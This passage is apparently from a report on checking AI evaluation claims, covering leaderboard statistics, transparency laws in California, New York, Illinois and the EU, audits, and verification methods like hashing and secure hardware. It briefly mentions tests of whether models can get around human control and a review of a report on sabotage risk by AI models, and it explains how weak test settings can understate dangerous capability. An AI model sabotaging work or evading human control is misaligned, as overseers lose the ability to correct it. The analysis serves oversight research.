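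That calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to make the lead statistically significant. The precision depends on m, the number of questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If the models are equally good, chance alone gives a difference of roughly √m questions in either direction. For a lead of 14 to exceed 1.96√m, m would have to be about 50 or less. Each model got more than 1,400 questions wrong, and two models from different developers are very unlikely to differ on so few of the 12,032 questions. The leaderboard therefore has to put one model first based on a difference that chance could explain.

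#### How 98.75 became 100

VIDRAFT's score on AIME 2026 was 100, using a majority vote over 16 attempts at each problem. Blanco gives the same model's average accuracy as 98.75%. If both figures come from the same attempts, the model got 474 of 480 answers right (30 problems × 16 attempts) and six wrong. Even if all six wrong answers were on one problem, the other ten attempts at it were right, so the majority vote was certain to give a perfect score.

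Voting is a legitimate way to use a model, and VIDRAFT disclosed it, but the leaderboard ranks its voted score against an averaged one. The second-place model, Beam-1.0-501B-A23B, scored 97.70. That must be an average over several passes, because a single pass or a vote over 30 problems can give 96.67 or 100 but nothing in between. The leaderboard shows VIDRAFT 2.30 points ahead, but comparing the two models' averages reduces the lead to 1.05 points, about a third of one problem. VIDRAFT's website advertises the result as the first perfect score on the official mathematics leaderboards.

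Voting can be one step in a longer procedure. VIDRAFT's *Darwin 28B Opus*, the card for a smaller model, describes a three-stage test. The model answers once, then votes among eight attempts where its confidence was low, then works further on answers still in dispute. The card for another small model, VIDRAFT's *darwin 28b reason*, reports 89.39% on GPQA Diamond using a "proprietary test-time reasoning engine". Someone who downloads that model and runs it without the engine is using a different system from the one VIDRAFT tested.

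First place can also mean little when a leaderboard has few entries. MMMU-Pro and ExtractBench had 11 each at the time of the audit. By November 19, VIDRAFT was claiming 16 first places. One was on BRIGHT, a test of finding relevant documents, where the runner-up was BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s.

### What other leaderboards ask for

Some leaderboards require much more evidence than a number. In 2025 the SWE-bench leaderboard asked teams to submit the fixes their system wrote, the test logs and a record of the agent's steps. Its organisers would add a check mark after running the system themselves on a random sample of tasks. MTEB, the main leaderboard for embedding models, asked for code that loads and runs the model and a list of its training datasets, so that readers could see which tests the model had been trained for. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard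 ran agents on a shared harness and encrypted their logs to keep the answers out of future training data.

An outsider who has the logs can recalculate the score, which can reveal a copying error, a faulty scoring rule or an undisclosed vote among several answers. If the code is available too, they can rerun the evaluation to see whether the model gives similar answers. A list of training data is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge and honesty, but it is a specific claim that others can later show to be false.

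Sites that run the tests themselves can publish the same material. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM gave every model the same five worked examples per subject, used the same prompts for all models except Claude, and released every prompt and prediction. It then compared its scores with those the developers had reported. Artificial Analysis, a commercial site, publishes its general test parameters, prompt templates and rules for extracting answers in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

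Such requirements reduce the number of entries. A hobbyist can fill in three values in a minute, but may not have kept logs or be able to package the code. Hugging Face chose a format that collects many scores over one that collects well-supported scores. That choice is reasonable for a directory but harder to defend for a ranking, where an undocumented score can place above a documented one.

### Checks that would cost the host little

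Hugging Face could close much of the gap without testing any models. Its software already validates each benchmark's eval.yaml when the owner uploads it. It could also validate result files and reject any entry that omits the number of attempts, how the developer combined them, or whether the model had tools. The leaderboard could then list voted and averaged scores separately. Developers could still enter false information, but they could no longer mislead readers just by leaving these details out.

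Each task also needs a simple rule for the unit of its scores, to prevent mix-ups. The two sample entries in Hugging Face's documentation list 20.90 for one benchmark and 0.412 for another, apparently a percentage and a fraction.

Once developers state the number of attempts, software can also check whether a score is arithmetically possible, as with Z.ai's 91.2 on GPQA Diamond. VIDRAFT's 94.44% on that benchmark could come from a single pass, because it equals 187 correct answers out of 198. Kimi K3's second-placed score of 93.50% could not, so it must be an average, and a developer who entered it as a single pass would have made a mistake. Psychologists check published averages for errors in much the same way. The method becomes less useful as attempts increase, because the possible scores get closer together. With 16 passes they are only 0.03 points apart, so almost any score rounded to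 one decimal place would fit.

The host can also count the questions in each benchmark, so it could print an approximate margin of error beside each accuracy score and show first place as shared when the leaders are as close as they are on MMLU-Pro. Because the repositories keep their history, a model's page could also state how many outside scores its author has removed and link to them. Developers could still reject a bad submission, but readers would be able to see that they had.

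Spot checks would cost more, but not much more if Hugging Face checked only first-place results on question-and-answer tests. If a model used Z.ai's full limit of 163,840 tokens on every question of GPQA Diamond, one pass would take about 32 million tokens and cost roughly $130 at $4 per million. Most answers are far shorter, so the actual cost should be lower, and a few passes would be enough to expose a large exaggeration. Agent benchmarks would cost much more. There were 44 first places in October, and VIDRAFT held a quarter of them. Hugging Face once tested 11,000 models on spare capacity, although those models wrote much shorter answers.

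## Safety documents that rest on the developer's word

Developers of the most capable models also test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks without supervision or get around human control. The results usually appear in a system card, a longer report on the tests and safety measures of a model as deployed. Outsiders can seldom rerun these tests, so governments have had to decide how far to trust the developer's account. Most have settled on self-attestation, which treats the developer's own statement as the evidence of compliance.

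### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and other states have copied much of it. The law applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have most of the duties.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic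 facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

The act doesn't require anyone to check the report. It names no tests and requires only summaries, so a developer could probably comply without stating the number of attempts, the tools or the effort level. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

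A model card can serve as the transparency report, so one document may contain both a GPQA score and a finding about biological weapons. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can apply to the weapons finding, but it would not normally cover an inflated GPQA score.

A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation for making false statements, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Even a company that barely qualifies as large earns more than that in a day, about $1.4 million in revenue. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the section on penalties applies only to large ones. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

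A developer that invents a result risks a fine, but one that runs a weak test and accurately reports that the model failed it may not have made a false statement. A court might still find the statement misleading if the developer knew how weak the test was, though the Attorney General would probably need evidence from inside the company to prove it. The act also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer a vague framework to one that promises particular tests.

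California's legislators considered a stricter version that would have required annual third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Further changes added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later analysis by the same committee. The final act has no audit requirement.

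New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. The duties to report on tests are almost word for word the same in both laws. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers must pay for. Large developers must file a statement with this office giving their owners, addresses and contacts, but the act doesn't require the statement to include test results. The office must review reports of safety incidents but isn't required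 to review transparency reports.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the change moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work as intended.

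Illinois's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of California's rules and adds a yearly audit from January 1, 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

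How much the audits reveal about tests will depend on what the auditors examine. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The audits must also cover the bill's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so auditors could reasonably compare published results with the saved records. But the bill doesn't require them to rerun a test or judge whether it was hard enough. A developer whose framework calls for a multiple-choice biology quiz complies with that requirement by giving the model the quiz.

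California has since passed SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers don't have to use them. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

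Congress could still override all of this before the first Illinois audit. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would displace state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Illinois's bill accepts compliance with federal rules as a substitute only if those rules include comparable outside audits, but that condition would not bind Congress.

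### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more documentation than the American laws, but the public sees less of it. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including its test methods and results. The developer has to give this to the European Commission's AI Office only on request.

An open-weight model is exempt from this duty if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Below that level, the developers of many models on Hugging Face don't have to give the EU test documentation. The American state laws don't exempt open-weight models. They count a model as deployed once others can use, modify or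 copy it, which includes uploading it to a hub, but their higher threshold and revenue test exclude nearly everyone who uploads one.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk by current standards, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Its Model Documentation Form mostly covers how the developer made the model, including the training process, the data and the energy use. The risk tests go in the Safety and Security Model Report, which developers that have signed this part of the Code send to the AI Office around the time of release. In it, they explain how they ran and scored the tests, how they got the best performance from the model and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The report must also include at least five random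 samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of the American laws requires developers to publish raw test material like this.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The public may get only a summary of the report, or nothing.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who intentionally or negligently breach the Act or give incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, but the Act doesn't require it to check every report.

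### Voluntary frameworks

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published one that names the capabilities it would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. Each company decides what to test and publish, and can revise its policy. The California legislature acknowledged these frameworks in SB 53, but found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. Where no AI law applies, a company that makes a false statement mainly risks its reputation, though general laws on deceptive advertising may apply.

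The developer writes the document under every one of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the test results | Must an outsider check them? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The public, as redacted summaries | No | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public, as redacted summaries | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The public, as redacted summaries | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
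| EU AI Act | The AI Office, on request | No, but the Commission may test the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Usually, for models with systemic risk | As under the AI Act |
| Voluntary frameworks | Whoever the company chooses | No | None specific to AI |

### Which way the errors are likely to point

A developer gains by making its model look capable on a hub but incapable in a test of dangerous capability, where a high score may delay the release or require expensive safeguards. The risk is therefore that the developer runs a weak test, giving the model less help than a determined criminal would.

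The test settings that developers can choose to raise an ordinary benchmark score can also be chosen to lower a score on a dangerous capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort and 67.1% at low effort. If those had been questions about growing pathogens, and the company had set its threshold for concern at 75%, it could have stayed below the threshold by testing at low effort, while still reporting the result accurately. A tight limit on output length, a poor scaffold or a missing tool could lower a score in the same way.

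Giving the model too few attempts also makes it look safer. Suppose that a model finds a working way into a network on 5% of tries. In five tries it will fail every time with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Real attackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so they would keep trying, and in 50 tries they would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. More generally, if a model fails all of n independent tries, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

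1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails a task in all five independent tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 100 failures in 100 tries, that limit falls to 3%. A statement that the model "never succeeded" therefore means little unless the developer also gives the number of tries.

Experiments with people have a similar weakness. To find out whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, a developer might give it to 20 people and give another 20 only a search engine. If the model doubles the true success rate from 20% to 40%, an experiment this size will find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Otherwise, the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant effect. It would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small samples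 make it hard for a developer to prove that its model beats rivals on a leaderboard, but they also make it hard to prove that the model is dangerous, which works in the developer's favor.

Honest mistakes will tend to favour the developer too, because broken tools and faulty tasks usually lower scores. A developer whose GPQA score is ten points too low will look for the bug, but a low score on a weapons test is the result everyone hoped for. OpenAI looked for faults in SWE-bench Verified because progress on it had slowed, but a company has much less reason to inspect the dangerous tasks its model failed.

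In a refusal test, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, so a high score is reassuring. A developer can inflate it by the usual methods, such as publishing the best run or training on the test. In a test of dangerous capability, a high score is worrying, so contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Lack of effort by the testers makes the model look safer in both kinds of test. For example, if they send only crude requests in a refusal test, the model will refuse nearly all of them.

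Developers don't always have an incentive to understate danger. A model that finds security flaws is valuable to companies that defend networks, so developers want to advertise that ability, and a frightening result attracts publicity. A reader who sees a large improvement in a system card's software scores and none in its hacking scores has reason to ask how much time and computing power each test allowed. The gap may still be real, since some models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, are unusually weak at hacking.

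Researchers could check whether developers' danger tests are weak by collecting cases in which a developer and an outside group ran the same test on the same model, and counting how often each got the higher score. With 30 such cases and no bias, each side should score higher about 15 times. If the outsiders scored higher in 21 or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation. That result would be surprising because outside testers usually have less time and know the model less well, so their scores should if anything be lower.

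### How much of the hub evidence carries over

Of the evidence from model hubs, the findings on missing information apply best to safety documents. In Mahule's audit, safety claims were the least well supported. The audit didn't cover system cards, but developers can leave out the details that were missing on hubs there too, because the laws don't require them. Making the documents longer doesn't solve this by itself. Angulo and colleagues found that system cards disclosed less about contamination than benchmark papers or third-party reports.

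Outsiders also have fewer ways to check a safety result than a GPQA score. Many of the most capable models are closed, and when someone tests one through the developer's paid service, its safeguards block the dangerous questions. To measure what the model could do without them, an outsider needs a version that only the developer can supply. The test questions may also be secret, because a good set of questions about making pathogens would help people who want to make them. Open-weight models are easier to test, because an outsider can download one and train it not to refuse. But their developers may not have published any safety results to compare against, as with GLM-5.2.

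Developers face similar commercial pressure at launch in both settings, but the figures on how often hub scores fail apply much less well to system cards. Only a few companies write system cards for the most capable models, and governments, competitors and journalists read them closely. A company that lied outright would risk more than a fine, because many employees would know about it. Some developers also let government institutes or private evaluators test their models before release, which almost never happens with a fine-tuned model on a hub.

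These differences protect best against fabrication. They protect less against weak tests, because even a close reader of a system card can't see how hard the developer tried unless the card includes that information. Outside testing helps if the outsiders choose the tests and have enough time. The transparency laws require large developers to state how involved outsiders were, but don't require any minimum involvement.

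### Risk sections on Hugging Face

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, is the largest direct study of safety reporting on a hub. They scanned the cards of 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found some evaluation in 15.9% and some account of risks, biases or limitations in 2.2%. Unlike earlier researchers, they removed placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training programs insert automatically. This lowered the count of risk sections considerably.

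The researchers then used logistic regression to examine which developers document risks. This method estimates how each feature of a model changes the odds of an outcome while the other features stay the same. Their first analysis covered 7,092 models with known size and training data. Models with an evaluation section had 2.49 times the odds of documenting risks compared with similar models without one. If a model without an evaluation section had a 6% chance of documenting its risks, a similar model with one would have about a 14% chance.

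The second analysis covered 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models with higher average scores were less likely to document risks, with each increase of one standard deviation associated with 53.4% lower odds. For a model with the group's average rate of 8.7%, that means a drop to about 4.3%. Companies on the leaderboard also had much lower odds of documenting risks than individuals, although the two groups did not differ clearly in the larger sample.

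Chakraborti and colleagues think that competing on accuracy may weaken developers' sense of responsibility. That is plausible, but the study can't separate it from other explanations. For example, someone who uploads a model mainly to climb a leaderboard may never have intended to write a proper card. The 53.4% estimate is also shaky because only about 69 of the 789 models documented any risks, and the regression used 24 predictors. That leaves about three models with documented risks per predictor, while statisticians often recommend at least ten. The direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size.

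Models trained on medical data were no more likely than others to have their risks documented, which is worrying if people use them for medical work. But the scan shows only that a developer wrote something in the risk section, not whether it was true or whether the developer had tested for the risk.

A model card can report a safety test and still give the reader little information. When Dhar and colleagues filled in their proposed form for Ai2's OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, they found one safety result, a score of 80.6 on a collection of tests called Tülu 3 Safety. They could find no metric for the score and no third-party risk assessment. They partly blame the design of model cards. The original template has a place for ethical considerations but none for safety evaluations, which were not yet a normal part of releasing a model in 2018.

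Individuals had uploaded about 88% of the usable models in the study by Chakraborti and colleagues, so the 2.2% figure can't be generalized to the large companies that the new laws cover. Those companies nearly always write something about risk, so the question is whether their tests justify their conclusions.

### Reviews of system cards

In 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website called AI Lab Watch, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Many of the scores looked high to him, especially on biology and hacking, and the companies usually did not explain why such scores meant that a model was safe, or what score would have changed their minds. He also thought that the companies were getting less out of the models in their tests than a skilled user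 could. This is one critic's reading, and the companies have released many models since, but any reader can check his complaint about missing thresholds against a system card.

Several researchers have tried to turn such complaints into a standard. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, lists what developers should report about tests for chemical and biological risks. The list includes how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, how people do on the same tasks, and what result would have led to a different conclusion. A reader would need roughly these details to recognise a weak test. None of the American laws requires them, although the EU Code calls for some of them in the report to the AI Office.

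The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed both the questions and the list of companies, so the drop doesn't prove that individual companies became more secretive. The index also covers disclosure about other topics, such as data and energy use, so a company could score well even if its tests for dangers were poor.

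### The case for taking the developer's word

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named particular tests in 2024 would now require several that the best models pass easily. SB 53 lets developers replace an outdated test as soon as they notice the problem. An outside check before every release could also take longer than the time between releases, though Illinois avoids this with yearly audits.

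Cost is a serious objection to requiring audits from small developers. Hugging Face's research, which Chakraborti and colleagues cite, found that people considered the risk section the longest and hardest part of a model card. Proper risk assessment takes several kinds of specialist, and most models on the hub come from one person working alone. Requiring audits from everyone would mostly stop hobbyists from publishing. An audit would be a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million, and Illinois requires audits only from companies of that size.

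The developer also has the most expertise. Its staff know which prompts, tools and settings get the best results from the model, and outsiders may not, as CAISI's low scores on SWE-bench Verified suggest. In a test of hacking ability, an outsider without that knowledge would make the model look safer than it is, so an independent result is not necessarily more cautious. California's legislators also cited the shortage of qualified auditors as the reason for the 2030 date in their abandoned audit rule.

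Some secrecy is justified. A full account of a weapons test could help people make weapons, details of a company's security could help thieves steal its models, and developers have trade secrets to protect. But these reasons justify limiting public access more than they justify having no outside check. Illinois lets auditors read unredacted documents on the company's premises, and the EU's AI Office can receive reports that it does not publish.

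Employees may provide the strongest protection when developers vouch for their own safety documents. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has no section on them.

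Employees who ran a test know whether the company shortened it or ignored a bad result, while an annual auditor might never find out. They are a weaker safeguard against the problem that worries Brundage and colleagues, an inadequate test that the whole team believes is good enough.

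## Ways to verify an evaluation claim

Suppose a developer uploads an open-weight model and reports 90% on GPQA Diamond. There are seven main ways to check all or part of this claim. The most obvious is to run the test again, and the most expensive is to prove the result mathematically, which hardly anyone could afford to do for a large model.

### Running the test again

A tester downloads the model, gives it the 198 questions under the stated settings, and compares the score with the developer's. If the tester and the developer each average 16 passes, the difference between their averages has a standard error of at most 0.75 points, so a tester would usually notice a claim inflated by 2 points. The tester's 16 passes would cost at most about $2,100, or about $130 each.

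Staff time is often the bigger cost, because somebody has to find the settings, get the software working and find out why the first attempt failed. CAISI, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do this for prominent models but could not do it for a whole hub. Coding agents (models that write and run programs) might be able to cover a whole hub.

Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv tried this in the summer of 2026, using papers accepted at ICML instead of model cards. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for the agents, Hugging Face told each one to read a paper, try to reproduce its main claims and, where feasible, run a substantial experiment on Hugging Face's machines. The agent recorded its commands, hardware and results in a public logbook. An automated judge then scored each claim, giving two points for a full reproduction or a full refutation, one for a reproduction at reduced scale,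 and none otherwise (Hugging Face, 2026).

Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was refuted or disputed. Many other attempts were inconclusive because code or data was missing or the agent had run only a small test. Some of the faults were real, such as an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long. Some authors confirmed the findings about their papers and began corrections.

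Other refutations turned out to be wrong, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A Hugging Face user who rebuilt the scoreboard from public files counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and false in another. One was a mathematical claim about a quantity α. An agent found that the claim failed at α = 2/3, the endpoint it named. Another agent found that it held at four smaller values and attributed a failure near the endpoint to slow convergence. The judge, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, accepted both conclusions because each logbook contained evidence for its own, so a verdict is better evidence about one logbook than about the paper.

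If a paper's experiments relied on an expensive commercial model, the challenge usually let an agent substitute a similar open one and still earn full marks. That rule is reasonable for a paper about a method, but it would not work for model cards, because a score on a model card is a claim about one particular model. Model cards should otherwise be easier to check, because running a public benchmark on a public model takes less interpretation than reproducing a research paper.

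Agents can also check code mainly by reading it, which takes fewer resources than rerunning every experiment. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used an agent to compare 100 papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could obtain. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged two to be wrong and another ten trivial. Few of the reviewed discrepancies were false alarms, but nobody measured how many faults the agent had missed. For comparison, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual venue for reproducibility research by people, accepted 16 papers this year, though its standards are presumably stricter.

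A rerun still can't detect memorised questions or discarded runs.

### Secret questions and advance plans

GPQA Diamond is already public, so a tester would need a new test that closely matches it. Suppose a model with a reported score of 90% on GPQA Diamond scores 80% on 198 new, closely matched questions. The 10-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which is good evidence that the original score overstates the model's ability. If the model scored 85% on the new questions, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

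Expert-level questions are expensive to write, and they don't stay secret forever. A tester can run an open-weight model privately, but testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer. Readers also have to trust whoever holds the questions, as they do with CAISI's PortBench. The owner could make this easier by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions before any testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Once the owner retires and releases the test, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the questions haven't changed.

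A test plan fixed in advance makes it harder to report only favorable results. The tester publishes which model, benchmarks, number of runs and scoring rule it will use before seeing any results, then reports everything in the plan. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A plan can also limit what researchers claim when their work doesn't go as intended. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) registered a plan for a measure called the "Construct Sensitivity Ratio". Some uses of the measure depended on a later check by people. When the researchers dropped that check, they followed the plan's fallback: they renamed the measure the "Contrast Selectivity Ratio" and withdrew the claims that had depended on the check.

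The developer in the example could register a plan to run GPQA Diamond 16 times with a standard prompt. But it could also run the test privately first and register the plan only after seeing a score of 90%. Advance plans are therefore more convincing when an outsider runs the test, or when the developer registers the plan before the model finishes training.

### Auditors with privileged access

If the developer tried ten prompts and published the best result, the evidence is in its own records, which most outsiders never see. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user. A few, especially government institutes in the UK and the US, had seen more, such as a model's reasoning or internal documents. Developers gave access voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts written case by case, and had a lot of influence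 over when tests took place, what they covered and what the evaluators could publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Duration | Access | Ability to detect faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of one system through the developer's service, and some internal information | Some honest errors |
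| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to the system, extensive internal documents and staff interviews | More errors, but fraud could still escape |
| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to the model's internals, and authority to look into any concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Enough to rule out significant deception |

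They consider AAL-1 the highest level that current practice reaches and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In an early example of AAL-1, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

An AAL-1 auditor could rerun GPQA Diamond on the developer's systems and ask to see the record of the original run. An AAL-2 auditor could also interview the engineers, and would have a fair chance of hearing about the other nine prompts. If the company had deleted the records and told its staff not to mention the other prompts, an audit at either level could easily miss them.

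These audits take weeks or months of specialists' time, and the results can soon go out of date because developers keep changing their models, filters and instructions. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire enough specialists. Brundage describes AVERI as a research institute that will run some pilot audits, and it does not plan to fill that gap itself.

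### Signed files and run logs

Hashes also work for models. A developer can publish the hashes of the model file, the questions and the scoring code beside the 90%, and sign this record with a secret digital key. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate its hash and check that it matches the record. A hash would have shown whether Z.ai's 91.2 came from the full or the compressed version of GLM-5.2, and that the Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena was not the one Meta had released.

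Hashing and signing take only minutes of computing time. Hugging Face already calculates hashes for the large files it stores, and NVIDIA signs models in its catalogue. But Hugging Face's format for scores doesn't require a hash, so a leaderboard score may not identify the exact file the developer tested.

A log can also tie the score to a particular run. In the ICML challenge, the logging software saved each command with its scripts, output and duration. It shortened long output, so Hugging Face also made participants upload the folder containing their work. A log like this from the developer, with all the model's answers, would let an outsider recalculate the 90% without running the model. Few safety tests come with such a record. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* that two tests can have the same reported result but very different evidence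 behind it, and proposes a measure of how well an outsider could reconstruct what happened.

A signature proves who issued a log and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the run took place, because the developer controls the computer that wrote the log. Still, inventing 198 long answers is harder than typing a false score. If the model's weights are open, an outsider can also calculate how likely the model was to produce each answer, which might expose answers copied from a stronger model.

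### Secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed section that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. It uses the key to sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to certify test scores:

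1. The developer and the auditor check the attestation to confirm that the sealed section is running software they both accept.
2. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the questions and scoring code, encrypted so that only the sealed section can read them.
3. The sealed section calculates hashes of everything it has received, runs the test and produces a single score.
4. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes, and publishes the statement in a public log.
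5. When people later use the model on similar hardware, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

An auditor can test a closed model without receiving the model or showing the developer the questions, so neither side has to trust the other.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that they had compressed to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed section, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. Secure testing therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as using a GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 for the GPU comparison, but in the detailed results that is the ratio between an ordinary processor and a GPU.)

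The prototype was also slow, generating 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the GPU. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens per question, one pass of GPQA Diamond would take more than 12 days and cost about $115. On the GPU it would take under three hours and cost about $2.40. A model that scores 90% would be far larger and wouldn't fit in the prototype. Some newer GPUs have secure modes, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times the cost of normal use.

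An attestation can also certify a misleading score. The prototype scored 51.4% on MMLU, but 57.4% when the researchers excluded answers that the scoring code couldn't read. The certificate would show only that the agreed code had produced the 51.4% score. A developer could also try prompts on ordinary machines until one scored 90%, then use the secure hardware for the final run.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several of these designs. Repeating the test on different manufacturers' hardware would let readers choose which certificate to trust, but a flaw in any one of the systems could then leak the model or the questions.

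### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace trust in the hardware with mathematics. It shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply a type of proof that is short and quick to check. For a benchmark score, the procedure works roughly as follows:

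1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model, such as a hash of its parameters, and keeps the parameters secret.
2. Software converts the model's calculations into a huge set of equations, which only a correct calculation can satisfy.
3. The developer runs the model on each question and saves the intermediate results.
4. It generates a proof that it knows parameters matching the commitment, and that these parameters and the intermediate results satisfy all the equations.
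5. Anyone can check the proofs against the public questions and answers, then count the correct answers.

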